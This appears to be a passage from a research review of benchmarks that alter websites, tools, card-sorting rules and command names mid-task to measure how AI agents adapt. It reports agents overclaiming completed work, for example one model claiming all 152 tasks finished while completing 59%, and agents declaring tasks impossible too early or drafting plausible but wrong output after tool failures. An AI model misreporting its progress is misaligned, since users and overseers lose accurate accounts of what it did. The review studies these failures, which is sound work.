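The models scored about 8 points lower with a messy layout and more than 20 points lower with a new rule for clicking. The altered layout and the click rule are in place from the start of the run, while failures and pop-ups occur during it. In the version without a notice, an agent could still work out the click rule from feedback, because a single click selects an item and only a double click opens it.

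The click rule lowered scores by 28 points, and the notice on the page recovered only 5 of them. So difficulty inferring the rule doesn't explain most of this loss. The models may have overlooked the notice, or they may have had trouble producing a double click through the harness, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations. The notice helped some models much more than others, with Claude Opus 4.5 gaining 10 points and GLM-4.6V almost none.

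Under the new click rule, 96% of runs contained the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58% in the clean setting, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. This repetition resembles perseveration, although the agents were continuing a convention from training, since single clicks had never worked on those elements during the run.

### Errors during the run

Some failures depend on timing, as when a page loads normally and then a request times out or the server returns an error. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) creates such failures with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the website and can alter the traffic in both directions. The experimenter chooses which request to interfere with, such as the third visit to a page, every third visit or a random one. Because the website doesn't change, the method works on existing benchmarks, even those whose code is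 private.

For a network error, the proxy waits ten seconds and returns an error page in place of the real one. A person would probably refresh the page, and Kara and colleagues expect an agent to do the same. Other settings return a server error or delay the code that makes the buttons work. To check that the proxy itself doesn't lower the success rate, they also run every task through it without adding errors, and find about the same rate as without the proxy.

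The tests used one agent on each of three benchmarks. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest. The table shows success rates in per cent. The "advice" columns show the rates for the same errors with an added instruction to refresh the page when a temporary error appears.

| Benchmark | No error | Network error | With advice | Server error | With advice |
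|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | 42 | 2 | 41 | 30 | 41 |

On WebVoyager, which uses live websites, the advice removed almost all of the drop. It helped much less on the other two benchmarks, and on REAL the success rate after a network error was lower with the advice than without it. The advice describes both the problem and the remedy, so the improved scores measure whether an agent can carry out a known fix rather than find one itself.

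These agents tended to give up too early. On WebArena, the average run shrank from 12.6 steps to 3.2 after a network error because the agent declared the task impossible. Bai and colleagues' agents often did the opposite, repeating a click that could never work. Both mistakes appear as the same drop in success in a matched pair, although one agent needs more persistence and the other less.

The WebVoyager harness also affected the outcome by sending the agent to Google after an error. The agent could often continue its task from there after a server error, but the redirect didn't help after a network error. Kara and colleagues suggest that the model took the network error to mean it couldn't reach Google either. The model didn't choose the redirect, so the much smaller drop after server errors shouldn't count as evidence that GPT-4o adapts well.

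The most damaging alteration in Yin and colleagues' benchmark falsely signals success. In one shopping task, the agent submits a request to return an item, but the network layer intercepts it and sends back a forged confirmation, so the return never reaches the server. To recover, the agent has to look at the order again, see that its status hasn't changed and find another way to submit the return. Gemini-3.1-Pro completed the task in the clean run, but in the altered run it accepted the confirmation and stopped at the fifth step. Of the six agents' 3,114 altered runs, 504 used this kind of alteration, and 70% of those 504 failed.

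### Agents that stop too soon

Yin and colleagues estimate that 75% of these agents' failures on altered sites were "belief failures", in which the agent ended the run although a required change was missing. Depending on the model, 54% to 85% of the runs that the agents ended themselves had failed.

The label "belief failure" is stronger than the evidence supports. A run counts as one whenever the agent uses its "finished" action without having made every required change, even if it admits in its last message that something went wrong. Most of these runs fall into a narrower subcategory, which requires the final reasoning to contain a word such as "saved" or "completed". But a keyword search can't distinguish "the return is completed" from "the return could not be completed". The forged confirmation shows that some cases are real, but their exact share is uncertain.

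Bai and colleagues found that agents claimed more successes than they had achieved even in the unaltered setting, and up to 5.3 times as many under altered click rules. Emelyanov and colleagues found that overclaiming varied widely between harnesses. With the OpenManus harness, GPT-5.6-luna reported finishing all 152 tasks but had completed 59% of them. With OpenHands, it reported finishing 64% and had completed 63%. The overclaiming seems to depend heavily on how the harness ends a run, so it is risky to read it as overconfidence in the model.

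The same model's actual success rate ranged from 59% to 80% across five harnesses. This spread is almost as large as the average drop in Yin and colleagues' benchmark, although it comes from single runs. Comparing two versions of a task is therefore informative only if both use the same harness, and the size of the gap may differ under another harness.

### What the pairing gains

A matched pair separates the effect of the change from the difficulty of the task, because the task, the site and the grader are the same in both runs. If agents do worse on a new benchmark with new websites and new tasks, nobody can tell which difference is responsible. The designer can also start from tasks that people already use, so the alterations appear in something close to ordinary work. GPT-5.5 gave 72% of Singh and colleagues' 345 alterations at least four points out of five for how plausibly they could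 arise in practice. But GPT-5.5 also invented the alterations, so its ratings are weaker evidence of realism than ratings by system administrators would be.

Agents vary from run to run, so a pair needs enough tasks or enough repetitions to make the difference reliable. Yin and colleagues ran each version of most tasks once per model. Treating all runs as independent, the standard error of Gemini-3.1-Pro's drop is

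$$\sqrt{\frac{0.721 \times 0.279}{519} + \frac{0.445 \times 0.555}{519}} \approx 0.029$$

or about 3 percentage points. A drop of 27.6 points is far outside what chance would produce. The difference between Claude Opus 4.7's drop (22.9 points) and Claude Sonnet 4.6's (22.2) is well within it.

Yin and colleagues also report that each agent failed between 39.6% and 68.0% of the tasks it had solved on the clean site. Single runs are less suitable for measuring this. An agent that solves every task 60% of the time, whether or not anything has changed, would fail 40% of the tasks it had just solved, even though its adaptation gap is zero. Real agents are more consistent, since they solve some tasks nearly always and others almost never, but part of the reported figure must still come from chance. Running the clean version twice would show how large that part is.

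Human results help show that the altered tasks are still reasonable. Bai and colleagues' human testers, who were computer science graduate students, passed every checkpoint in every setting, and double clicks added less than one step to their average. Yin and colleagues recorded people on 140 of their tasks. With the change, people's success fell from 76.4% to 66.4% on the first attempt, and from 80.7% to 75.0% when they repeated the same task straight away. Yin and colleagues point out that the agents' drops are three to five times as large as the drop on the repeated attempt. The agents had no second attempt, however, so people's first attempt is the fairer comparison. The agents' drops are about two to three times as large as the drop on that attempt, though the human figure covers only part of the tasks.

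### What a single result hides

The size of a gap depends on what counts as success. When Yin and colleagues counted any run that earned at least half of the available credit as a success, the agents' average drop shrank from 22.9 to 16.6 points. Some agents evidently did much of the work on the altered sites without finishing it, and a pass-or-fail score counts those runs as failures.

A final result also leaves out the extra time or steps needed to recover, so an agent that succeeds after 90 steps scores the same as one that succeeds after ten. People in Yin and colleagues' study took 8% longer on the altered sites on their first attempt and 23% longer on their second. For agents, the increase can be much larger. GPT-5.2 averaged 66 steps in Bai and colleagues' clean setting and 96 with the unannounced click rule, close to the limit of 100.

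A failed run doesn't show where the agent went wrong. In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to build a login service, and the altered environment contains a database setting that lets the program build normally but makes it crash when it starts. In one run, GPT-5.5 built the program, confirmed that the file existed and stopped without launching it, so it never saw the crash. In the `nohup` task, GPT-5.4-mini saw that its command had been refused and kept trying it until the run ended. Both runs score zero and add the same amount to the adaptation gap, although GPT-5.5 needed to test its work and GPT-5.4-mini needed to make sense of an error it had already seen. To separate such cases, Singh and colleagues also ran a disclosed condition and labelled how far each run got in dealing with the change.

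## Silent switches in card sorting and tool choice

A record of every choice after a hidden switch can show whether an agent stuck with its old approach, tried alternatives at random, or found the right approach and then lost it. Psychologists have long tested people this way. Several research groups have given language models the best-known of these tests, a card-sorting task, and one researcher has built a version that uses tools instead of cards.

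### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

The card-sorting test goes back to a 1948 paper by David Grant and Esta Berg. Four option cards stay on the table, for example one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The player matches each new card to one of them by colour, shape or number. A hidden rule sets which of the three counts, and the player hears only whether the match is correct. A card with two red crosses goes with the red triangle under the colour rule, with the green stars under the number rule, and with the yellow crosses under the shape rule. Once the player gets ten cards in a row right, the examiner changes the rule without saying so.

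Suppose the rule changes from colour to shape, and the player puts the two red crosses with the red triangle. The player has had no sign of the change yet, so this error is unavoidable. If the player keeps sorting by colour after hearing "incorrect", psychologists call the further errors perseverative. A player who tries number instead also makes an error, but a useful one, because it leaves shape as the only possibility. In a different fault, called failure to maintain set, the player sorts several cards correctly and then slips, although the rule hasn't changed. "Set" here means the rule the player has settled on.

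Overall accuracy hides these differences. *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the rule on a fixed schedule, every 12 or 15 cards, and scores the share of correct matches. A model that always sorted by colour would get about a third of the cards right, which is close to the quarter or so that a model choosing at random would get, even though only the first model perseverates.

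### Why two studies from 2025 disagree

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three leading 2024 models that accept images as well as text. Each run had 64 cards, and the main score was based on how many times a model got ten correct in a row, with a maximum of five. When the models read the cards as text and reasoned step by step before answering, their average scores ranged from 4.6 to 5.0, compared with 4.7 for thirty human volunteers.

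de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion with six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models sorted 102 cards and got between 27% and 44% right, compared with about 77% for people in an earlier study. They did no better after seeing more cards under the same rule, and all six got worse as the run went on.

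The results probably differ mainly because de Langis and colleagues made the models answer with a number alone. When Hao and colleagues did the same, none of their models averaged more than 0.5 out of five, but the same models matched people once they could reason. De Langis and colleagues argue that people sort these cards quickly and without much deliberation, so letting a model reason at length would make the comparison unfair. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare models with people. But agents usually reason between actions, so the condition with reasoning is better evidence of how they would adapt.

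The studies also differ in when the rule changes. Hao and colleagues change it only after ten correct answers in a row, so a model that never learns the first rule never faces a change. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered directly from text, it never reached a change in five of its ten runs, so those runs don't measure adaptation. Perseverative errors can occur only after a change, so Claude's average of 15.9 over all ten runs means an average of about 32 in the other five, out of roughly 48 remaining cards. In those runs, it mostly kept using the old rule until the end.

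For the same reason, a low count of perseverative errors can be a bad sign. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged only 1.7 when it answered directly from images, because it learned the first rule in one run out of ten. Even a good player can't get close to zero, since each rule change causes one unavoidable error unless the next card happens to match under both rules. Claude's 6.3 in its best condition is therefore close to the minimum for a run with five changes.

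De Langis and colleagues change the rule on a schedule, whether or not the model has learned it. Every run therefore includes rule changes, but a model that never learned to sort by number can't be stuck on that rule after it changes. Random choices would match the previous rule about a quarter of the time. The six models matched it 31% to 50% of the time, roughly as often as they matched the current rule. The models seemed to sort by features of the cards, but the feedback had little effect on which feature they used.

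The instructions also affect scores. Hao and colleagues told their models that the rule would never combine two features. Without that sentence, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 4.8 to 2.6, GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5, and Claude only from 5.0 to 4.7. De Langis and colleagues averaged over 30 wordings and formats, which reduces the effect of any single phrasing. But only one of their three instruction texts warns that the rule may change, and the original text contains a mistake. Its worked example for the number rule marks "four green triangles" as the correct match for "two yellow triangles", which is a match by shape. Nobody has measured how much this mistake affected the models' scores.

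A model could also do well because it has read about the test. Hao and colleagues checked for this with a disguised version in which the player classifies alien planetary systems by orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The results were about the same, so the models weren't relying on the familiar cards, though they may still have recognised the structure of the puzzle.

### Harder versions with newer models

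*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tests ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a version of the card-sorting test in which the rule changes after five correct answers in a row. The easy setting has the usual three rules. The hard one adds a fourth, background colour, and allows 96 cards instead of 64. The paper also includes variants with ambiguous cards, which match one option on several features. If a card matches an option on both colour and shape, a player who is told "correct" can't tell which of the two is the rule.

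Their score rewards speed. If a player needs $g_i$ cards to complete rule $i$, and completes $n_c$ of the $N$ rules in the run, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\frac{5}{g_i}$$

A player who makes two errors and then gets five right scores 5/7, or about 0.71, for that rule. Eleven people averaged 0.78 overall, and 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models could. The best models matched or exceeded people on text. As a group, the models came closer to human scores on card sorting than on the benchmark's two other psychological tests. Images and the fourth rule lowered the models' scores.

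The formula gives the first rule the same weight as the later ones, so a slow start lowers the score before anything has changed. Separate error rates help distinguish a slow start from trouble adapting. Haznitrama and colleagues found that weaker models working from images made most of their errors after they had already found the right rule. They sometimes drifted away from it and sometimes went back to a rule that the feedback had already excluded. Automatic notes of the current state and past moves seemed to help most in the hard image setting, but the improvement just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

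| | Hao and colleagues | de Langis and colleagues | Haznitrama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 proprietary | 6 open-weight | 10, mostly proprietary |
| Cards per run | 64 | 102 | up to 64 or 96 |
| Rule changes | after 10 correct in a row | on a fixed schedule | after 5 correct in a row |
| Reasoning before answering | with and without | without | with |
| Feedback | correct or incorrect | correct or incorrect | correct or incorrect |
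| Comparison with people | 30 volunteers | earlier studies | 11 volunteers |
| Result | human level with reasoning, very poor without | far below people | best models at human level on text |

### From cards to tools

Card sorting bears little resemblance to the work that agents do. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) keeps the hidden switch but replaces the cards with tools. Psychologists use "set-shifting" to mean moving from one rule to another. In the main experiment, an agent handles 90 requests in one session, one per turn, each to find a meeting time for certain people and draft an email.

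The agent has three groups of five tools for looking up free times. All fifteen accept the same inputs and return results in the same format, differing only in name and description. The agent also has a written guide to each group, called a skill, that lists the group's tools. Only one group works at a time. The others return a failure message with no explanation, which corresponds to "incorrect" in the card test. Separate tools for supporting information, such as time zones and room availability, always work.

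Group A works for the first 15 turns, and then group B takes over. After turn 40, Ye saves the session and continues it in three copies:

- in the reversal, group A works again;
- in the novel switch, group C works for the first time;
- in the no-change control, group B keeps working.

After turn 65, the reversal and novel copies each split into three in the same way, while the control copy ends, so one starting history produces nine endpoints. Ye names them by the order in which the groups worked, so ABC is a run in which C replaced B at turn 40. The copies share everything up to the split, including the agent's earlier choices. Each model has 16 starting histories, with the tools listed in varying orders so that no group benefits from always coming first.

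### Set-shifting accuracy

The main score starts from the target share $s_k$, the fraction of the agent's lookup calls in the period after switch point $k$ that go to the working group. Set-shifting accuracy multiplies these shares over all $K$ periods:

$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

This is the probability that lookup calls drawn at random, one from each period, would all go to the working group. Ye also reports task completion. A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working lookup tool, uses the supporting tools that the request needs, and takes no forbidden action, such as sending an email when the user wanted only a draft. Calls to failed tools don't affect completion.

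The two scores can give opposite impressions. Another of Ye's tool sets, for investigating faults in computer systems, has four groups. In the simpler schedule for this set, the working group changes every 15 turns, so a run of 60 turns contains three switches. Suppose an agent calls one tool from each group on every turn. A quarter of its calls hit the working group in each period, so

$$\Phi = \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{64} \approx 0.016$$

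But every turn includes a call to the working group, so the agent can complete all 60. The table compares it with three other hypothetical agents, which all start with the group that works first.

| Agent | $\Phi$ | Turns completed |
|---|---|---|
| Calls all four groups every turn | 0.016 | 60 of 60 |
| Changes group as soon as a tool fails | 0.58 to 0.82 | 60 of 60 |
| Adapts to two switches, misses the third | 0 | 45 of 60 |
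| Never leaves the first group | 0 | 15 of 60 |

Even an agent that changes group immediately can't score 1, because it needs one to three failed calls to find the new group, and these count against its 15 successful calls. The score is a product, so an agent that adapts twice but gets a zero for another switch scores zero, the same as one that never adapts.

Multiplying the shares also makes long runs look worse than short ones. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) concluded in its first version, from July, that earlier switches affect how some models respond to later ones. By the multiplied score, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 did much better on the path ABAB (0.15) than on ABCB (0.03). The revised version compares only the share in the final period, which is 0.40 on one path and 0.39 on the other. MiMo's low share in the C period had pulled down its multiplied score for ABCB,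 and Ye now concludes that the path adds little.

### What happened after the switch

The July version covered two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-V2.5. The revised version adds Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.5, and a much smaller run of Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows set-shifting accuracy and the share of completed turns for the three copies that begin after turn 40.

| Model | No change | Reversal | Novel switch |
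|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82, 94% | 0.41, 75% | 0.38, 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22, 100% | 0.31, 99% | 0.06, 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64, 80% | 0.45, 74% | 0.15, 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28, 98% | 0.27, 100% | 0.14, 87% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's set-shifting accuracy was about 0.40 lower with either switch than in the control (p < 0.001 for both). Its share of completed turns was 19 percentage points lower with the reversal and 28 points lower with the novel switch. These averages include some runs in which nearly all of DeepSeek's calls went to the working group and others in which almost none did, usually because it had settled on one group early and stayed there.

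GPT-5.5, by contrast, kept calling the working group but also called others, so its set-shifting accuracy was low even when nothing changed. After the novel switch, DeepSeek had higher set-shifting accuracy than GPT-5.5 (0.38 against 0.14), but GPT-5.5 completed more turns (87% against 66%).

MiMo scored higher after the reversal than in the control because it had never fully moved to group B. Only 40% of its calls went to B in the control, but 82% went to group A once A worked again. An agent can therefore score well after a reversal because it missed the previous switch. The same problem arises in card sorting when a model hasn't learned the first rule. Ye deals with it by checking which runs had settled on B, meaning that at least 80% of calls in turns 36 to 40 went there. DeepSeek met this standard in 12 of 16 histories and Gemini in 10, but MiMo and GPT-5.5 did so in only two each. In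 the DeepSeek and Gemini runs that had settled on B, turns that missed the working group after the novel switch almost always went back to B (100% and 93%, respectively), which psychologists call perseveration.

In one transcript, DeepSeek had used group A from the start and never moved to B. When the working tools switched to group C, it called two group A tools, wrote "All failed", and drafted an email proposing 1:30 pm, although the user had asked for a morning meeting. It took the afternoon time from the time-zone tool, which returned some free slots. It did much the same for the other 24 turns before the next switch point. In another run, MiMo named the tools that had failed and tried more, but only from groups A and B. The time-zone tool is a weakness in the design because it let an agent write a plausible email without a working lookup tool, which gave it less reason to keep searching.

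### The "adaptive" prompt

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded, move to another group as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn. The table shows averages over all endpoints, from 16 histories without the instruction and eight with it. The last column is the share of turns, after a switch to the novel group C, in which the agent never called the working group.

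| Model | Set-shifting accuracy | Turns that missed group C |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 → 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 → 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 → 0.15 | 34% → 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 → 0.32 | 61% → 52% |

In one run with the instruction, DeepSeek called a group B tool at turn 41. The call failed, so it tried A, then C, and used only C from then on. The model could therefore find the new group, but it often didn't look for it without the instruction. For GPT-5.5, much of the rise in set-shifting accuracy must come from dropping the extra calls, since it was already reaching the working group on most turns. The instruction forbids mixing groups, which the score also penalises, so a large gain in the score doesn't mean an equally large gain in adaptation. The agent also learns from the instruction that tools may stop working, so the condition is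 no longer fully silent.

The July version also tried a "polymath" instruction, which encouraged DeepSeek to rotate among tools. The model used about twice as many different tools as with the adaptive instruction, but it didn't consistently choose tools from the working group more often. A clearer error message, indicating that the failed tool was temporarily unavailable, didn't help much either. DeepSeek's average set-shifting accuracy was 0.34 with the clearer message and 0.36 with the bare one, though each average comes from only four runs.

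These comparisons use sixteen histories, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for DeepSeek's 0.41 after the reversal runs from about 0.25 to 0.57. Ye found the same patterns when repeating part of the experiment in a second harness, but with only four runs per model. Ye also suggests that more capable models tend to keep the working group and add others, while weaker ones drop it. Because this is based on four main models, it remains a hypothesis worth testing.

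The tools are also simulated, and each group either always works or always fails, so one failure is enough to show that a group has stopped working. Real services also have temporary faults, like the timeouts that Toh and colleagues build into their test. Li and colleagues include a task closer to this, in which two options are rewarded 80% and 20% of the time and the odds swap halfway through, so a single failure is weak evidence of a change. Ye proposes making the tools' reliability random as a next step.

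### Is calling every tool a failure?

In the July version, many of DeepSeek's runs with the four-group set settled into the routine that scores 0.016. But the skills for that set described the groups as separate feeds, each showing a different part of the system, and included the instruction "To see the whole picture, you need all of them." An agent that called all four was following its instructions. When Ye described the same tools as rival providers that could each do the job, the agent used fewer groups per turn in 53 of 64 matched pairs. In a five-group set, GPT-5.5 went from calling all five groups per turn to about one. The low score under the first description is therefore not evidence that the agent failed to adapt.

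The meeting tools had neutral descriptions, so GPT-5.5 had no instruction to hedge there. Ye notes that redundant calls protect against faults but add delay and can run into usage limits. Over the 60-turn schedule, calling four groups every turn takes 240 lookup calls. An agent that sticks with one group until it fails needs 60 successful calls, plus at most three failed ones at the start and after each of the three switches, so no more than 72. Both agents complete every turn. In this test, then, hedging takes over three times as many calls and gains little beyond some time saved on the few turns when a tool has just failed.

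That conclusion depends on the failures being visible. In the warehouse example, the stock tool returned 20 without any error, and only a second source could reveal that something was wrong. An agent would catch such a change by regularly comparing two tools, but not by waiting for a failure message. So hedging is sensible when a broken tool gives believable wrong answers and wasteful when it reports its own failure. An agent often can't know in advance which kind of failure it will face, so some redundancy is reasonable early on, though less so after the same tool has failed 20 times in a row.

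Ye recommends reporting completion, target share and the number of groups called as separate figures, and accepts that focusing only on the working group isn't always best. All of this concerns tools that only look things up. If a call changes something, such as by booking a room or sending an email, an agent can't safely try every group at once, because more than one call might succeed. Ye's checker blocks such actions unless the user asks for them, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a model that calls several groups for a lookup would avoid doing so for these actions.

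## Rules and tools learned in the test, then altered

An agent's expectations about `grep` or a web calendar come from training, so a tester who breaks one of these tools can only infer what the agent believed beforehand. A tester can instead put the agent in an environment that its training can't have covered, let it learn how things work there, and then change how they work. The tester then knows which knowledge came from the episode and which parts of it the change made false.

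*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) argues for the learning half of this approach. It contrasts games whose rules the agent has to infer with tests on games such as Go, where agents first practise for millions or billions of steps. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea in twenty games with hidden rules, some of which deliberately contradict ordinary game knowledge. Ten of the games change the visible situation between attempts, but the core rule never changes. An agent can therefore do well without ever doubting a rule it has found, a habit that would hurt its performance if the rule later changed.

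### Commands with meaningless names

The terminal built by Toh and colleagues has 28 working commands for jobs such as listing a folder, reading a file or testing a network connection. The software replaces the command names with codes, gives the parameters and output fields meaningless labels, and removes the descriptions. Three control commands keep their names, so the agent can always submit an answer, skip a task or end the episode. If the agent calls a command with the wrong parameters, the error message lists the expected ones, but the agent has to work out the rest by trial and error.

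An episode has five tasks, each of which needs four commands and allows up to 100 actions. In one task, the agent has to find an encrypted file, read it, decode it and decrypt it. Later tasks should take fewer actions, because the agent already knows some of the codes.

In the reassignment condition, the software picks seven of the 28 codes after each task and rotates their functions in a closed loop, so each of the seven takes over another's function. The other 21 codes keep their functions. In another condition, 15% of valid calls time out. In a third, some tasks start a countdown, and the agent has ten actions to finish before the environment resets.

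### Recovering the map by tracing the cycle

Because the functions move around a loop, an agent with a complete map can find a lost command cheaply. Here is an invented example with four commands:

| Code | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| `fn_a` | lists a folder | tests a connection |
| `fn_b` | reads a file | lists a folder |
| `fn_c` | decodes text | reads a file |
| `fn_d` | tests a connection | decodes text |

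Suppose the agent needs to read a file and has only the "before" column in its notes.

1. It calls `fn_b` and gets a folder listing. Its notes say that listing used to belong to `fn_a`, so `fn_a` must now do something else.
2. It calls `fn_a` and gets a connection test, which used to belong to `fn_d`.
3. It calls `fn_d` and gets decoded text, which used to belong to `fn_c`.
4. It calls `fn_c` and reads the file.

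The search took three extra calls and gave the agent the complete new map. The agent needed to know only that each code runs one function and each function has one code, not that the functions had moved in a loop. It can recognise the functions because a function's output keeps the same labels when the function moves.

With seven functions in the loop, the search costs six extra calls, compared with about 14 for trying the 28 codes at random. A task needs four functions, and sometimes none of them has moved. The expected extra cost per task is therefore

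$$\left(1 - \frac{\binom{21}{4}}{\binom{28}{4}}\right) \times 6 \approx 4.25 \text{ actions}$$

The best models didn't search this way. After finding that a code had changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro called the next code in the chain within three actions 11.0% of the time, about the same as the 10.8% expected from choosing at random among the codes it had mapped. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 14.1% of the time, slightly above its chance rate of 10.6%, and was no more likely to follow the chain at high reasoning effort than at low.

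Toh and colleagues calculate that Gemini took 5.6 times the ideal number of actions to recover, and Sonnet 7.5 times. These ratios overstate the effect of the change. The calculation allows five actions for solving each later task and counts the rest as recovery, but the models averaged about 10 and 16 actions on these tasks even when no codes moved. Subtracting those averages instead gives about 4.4 and 4.8 times the ideal. The ideal also assumes that the agent has mapped all 28 commands during the first task. Gemini had mapped about 21 by then and Sonnet about 22, so some chains would have led to an entry missing from the notes.

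### Where the fall from 93 to 3 per cent comes from

Toh and colleagues' main result is that the agent solved all five tasks in 3% of episodes, down from 93%. The table gives averages over 15 models, with 20 episodes per model in each condition.

| Condition | Episodes completed | Tasks solved, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 0.93 | 4.88 |
| Scrambled names | 0.32 | 2.31 |
| Scrambled, with reassignment | 0.23 | 1.87 |
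| Scrambled, with timeouts | 0.26 | 2.09 |
| Scrambled, with countdowns | 0.19 | 1.87 |
| Scrambled, with all three | 0.03 | 0.84 |

Of the 90 points lost, 61 are lost when the names become meaningless, before anything changes during the episode. The clean run for reassignment is the scrambled condition without reassignment, so the adaptation gap is nine points.

The nine-point average drop probably understates the effect on models that can learn the commands at all. Six of the 15 models completed no episodes in the plain scrambled condition, so their scores could not fall. Among the other nine, average completion fell from 0.53 to 0.38, a gap of about 16 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell furthest, from 0.45 to zero. The all-or-nothing score also magnifies small weaknesses, since an agent that solves each task 80% of the time would complete only about a third of its episodes.

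Claude Sonnet 5's results show that the headline score is a poor guide to how well a model handles reassignment. Sonnet completed every episode with scrambled names, even when the codes also moved. With countdowns, it completed 70%. With all three difficulties together it completed none, although it solved an average of 2.85 tasks per episode. Toh and colleagues didn't test the difficulties in pairs, so it is unclear which combination was responsible. One plausible explanation is that Sonnet recovers from reassignment by searching widely, which a countdown prevents. It averaged 37 actions on each later task with reassignment, and a countdown allows ten.

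Sonnet's perfect score with reassignment also took more actions, 194 per episode compared with 116 when the codes stayed the same.

Reasoning effort also made a large difference here. At low effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of episodes without reassignment and 10% with it. At high effort, it completed 100% and 90%. Gemini's low-effort failures all came from ending the episode early, whereas Sonnet's came from running out of actions.

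Toh and colleagues also gave four models a memory where they recorded what each code does, and the harness showed them these notes at every step. Memory raised completion by 14 points on average with reassignment, but also by eight points without it, so only about six of the 14 points reflect better adaptation.

### Hidden rules for making decisions

In *AdaExploreBench*, the agent has to learn how to make a decision. It might play a production planner deciding what to do about a work order. Each case consists of eight numbers, only three of which matter. The agent chooses among four actions of increasing strength: keep the current schedule, reorder the work on the same line, authorise overtime, or move the order to another line. Other episodes are set in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity.

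A hidden rule turns the three relevant numbers, called factors, into a single value $e$ that determines how strong the action should be. It first rescales each factor to a value $x_j$ between −1 and 1. Each factor has a direction $d_j$, +1 if higher values call for a stronger action and −1 if they call for a weaker one. Three of the four rule families also compare each rescaled factor with a threshold $t_j$, giving a margin $m_j = d_j(x_j - t_j)$.

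| Family | How the factors combine | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | A high value on one factor can make up for a low value on another | $e = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$ |
| Conjunctive | Every condition must hold, so the weakest one decides | $e = \min_j m_j$ |
| Disjunctive | One strong condition is enough | $e = \max_j m_j$ |
| Lexicographic | The rule checks the factors in order of priority, and the first clear one decides | $e$ = margin of the first factor with $\lvert m_j \rvert > \delta$ |

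Here $w_j$ is a weight (negative for a factor that calls for weaker action), $b$ is a constant, and $\delta$ is how far a factor must be from its threshold to count as clear. If no factor is clear, the one with the lowest priority determines the result.

The rule then converts $e$ to a score $s$ between −1 and 1. The mildest action is best when $s$ is below −0.5, the next when it is between −0.5 and 0, the next when it is between 0 and 0.5, and the strongest when it is above 0.5.

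An episode has 96 cases, in 12 batches of eight. To probe the rule before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 cases and see the payoff of all four actions in each. It then chooses an action for every real case and sees the payoffs of its choices. It has a definition of each family, but it doesn't know which one applies, which factors matter or whether the rule will change. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. Another factor replaces one of its factors and a second factor reverses direction, but the family stays the same.

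In the default setting, the harness removes finished cases and answers from the agent's history but keeps the payoffs and the probes, so the agent has to learn the rule mainly from cases it made up. The designers also ask the agent before the change and again at the end which factors matter, and they count how often it repeats old probes.

### A small case

The factors below come from one of the benchmark's production-planning episodes, which uses an additive rule, but the weights and rescaled values are invented. Before the change, the rule uses remaining labour hours (+), the trend in the line's output (−) and a machine's expected recovery time (+). Afterwards, forecast machine downtime (+) replaces recovery time, and the sign of the output trend changes from − to +.

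Suppose a work order has the rescaled values −0.4 for labour, −0.7 for the output trend, and 0.3 for both recovery time and forecast downtime. If each factor has a weight of 0.5 in its direction, the constant is zero and the result serves directly as the score, then

$$s_{\text{before}} = 0.5(-0.4) - 0.5(-0.7) + 0.5(0.3) = 0.30$$

$$s_{\text{after}} = 0.5(-0.4) + 0.5(-0.7) + 0.5(0.3) = -0.40$$

The best action has changed from overtime to reordering the work. An agent that finds the new factor but misses the reversal still calculates 0.30 and chooses overtime.

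The payoff of action $k$ depends on how close the score is to that action's reference point $c_k$, which is −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 or 0.75:

$$u_k(s) = \frac{1}{3}\left(4\,\frac{e^{-8(s-c_k)^2}}{\sum_j e^{-8(s-c_j)^2}} - 1\right)$$

At $s = -0.40$, the four actions yield 0.07, 0.56, −0.30 and −0.33, from mildest to strongest. Keeping the schedule is the second-best choice, while overtime is almost as bad as the worst.

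An agent can detect the reversal by probing two cases that differ only in the output trend. GPT-6 Sol did this in the actual episode, right after the change. With the higher trend, the payoff for overtime was 0.12 instead of −0.08, and the payoff for reordering was 0.51 instead of 0.67, so a higher trend now favoured stronger action. The model then chose the strongest action for an order that needed only reordering. Its final report named the correct new factor but still gave the old direction for the output trend. The designers picked this episode as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

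### How far accuracy fell and how much came back

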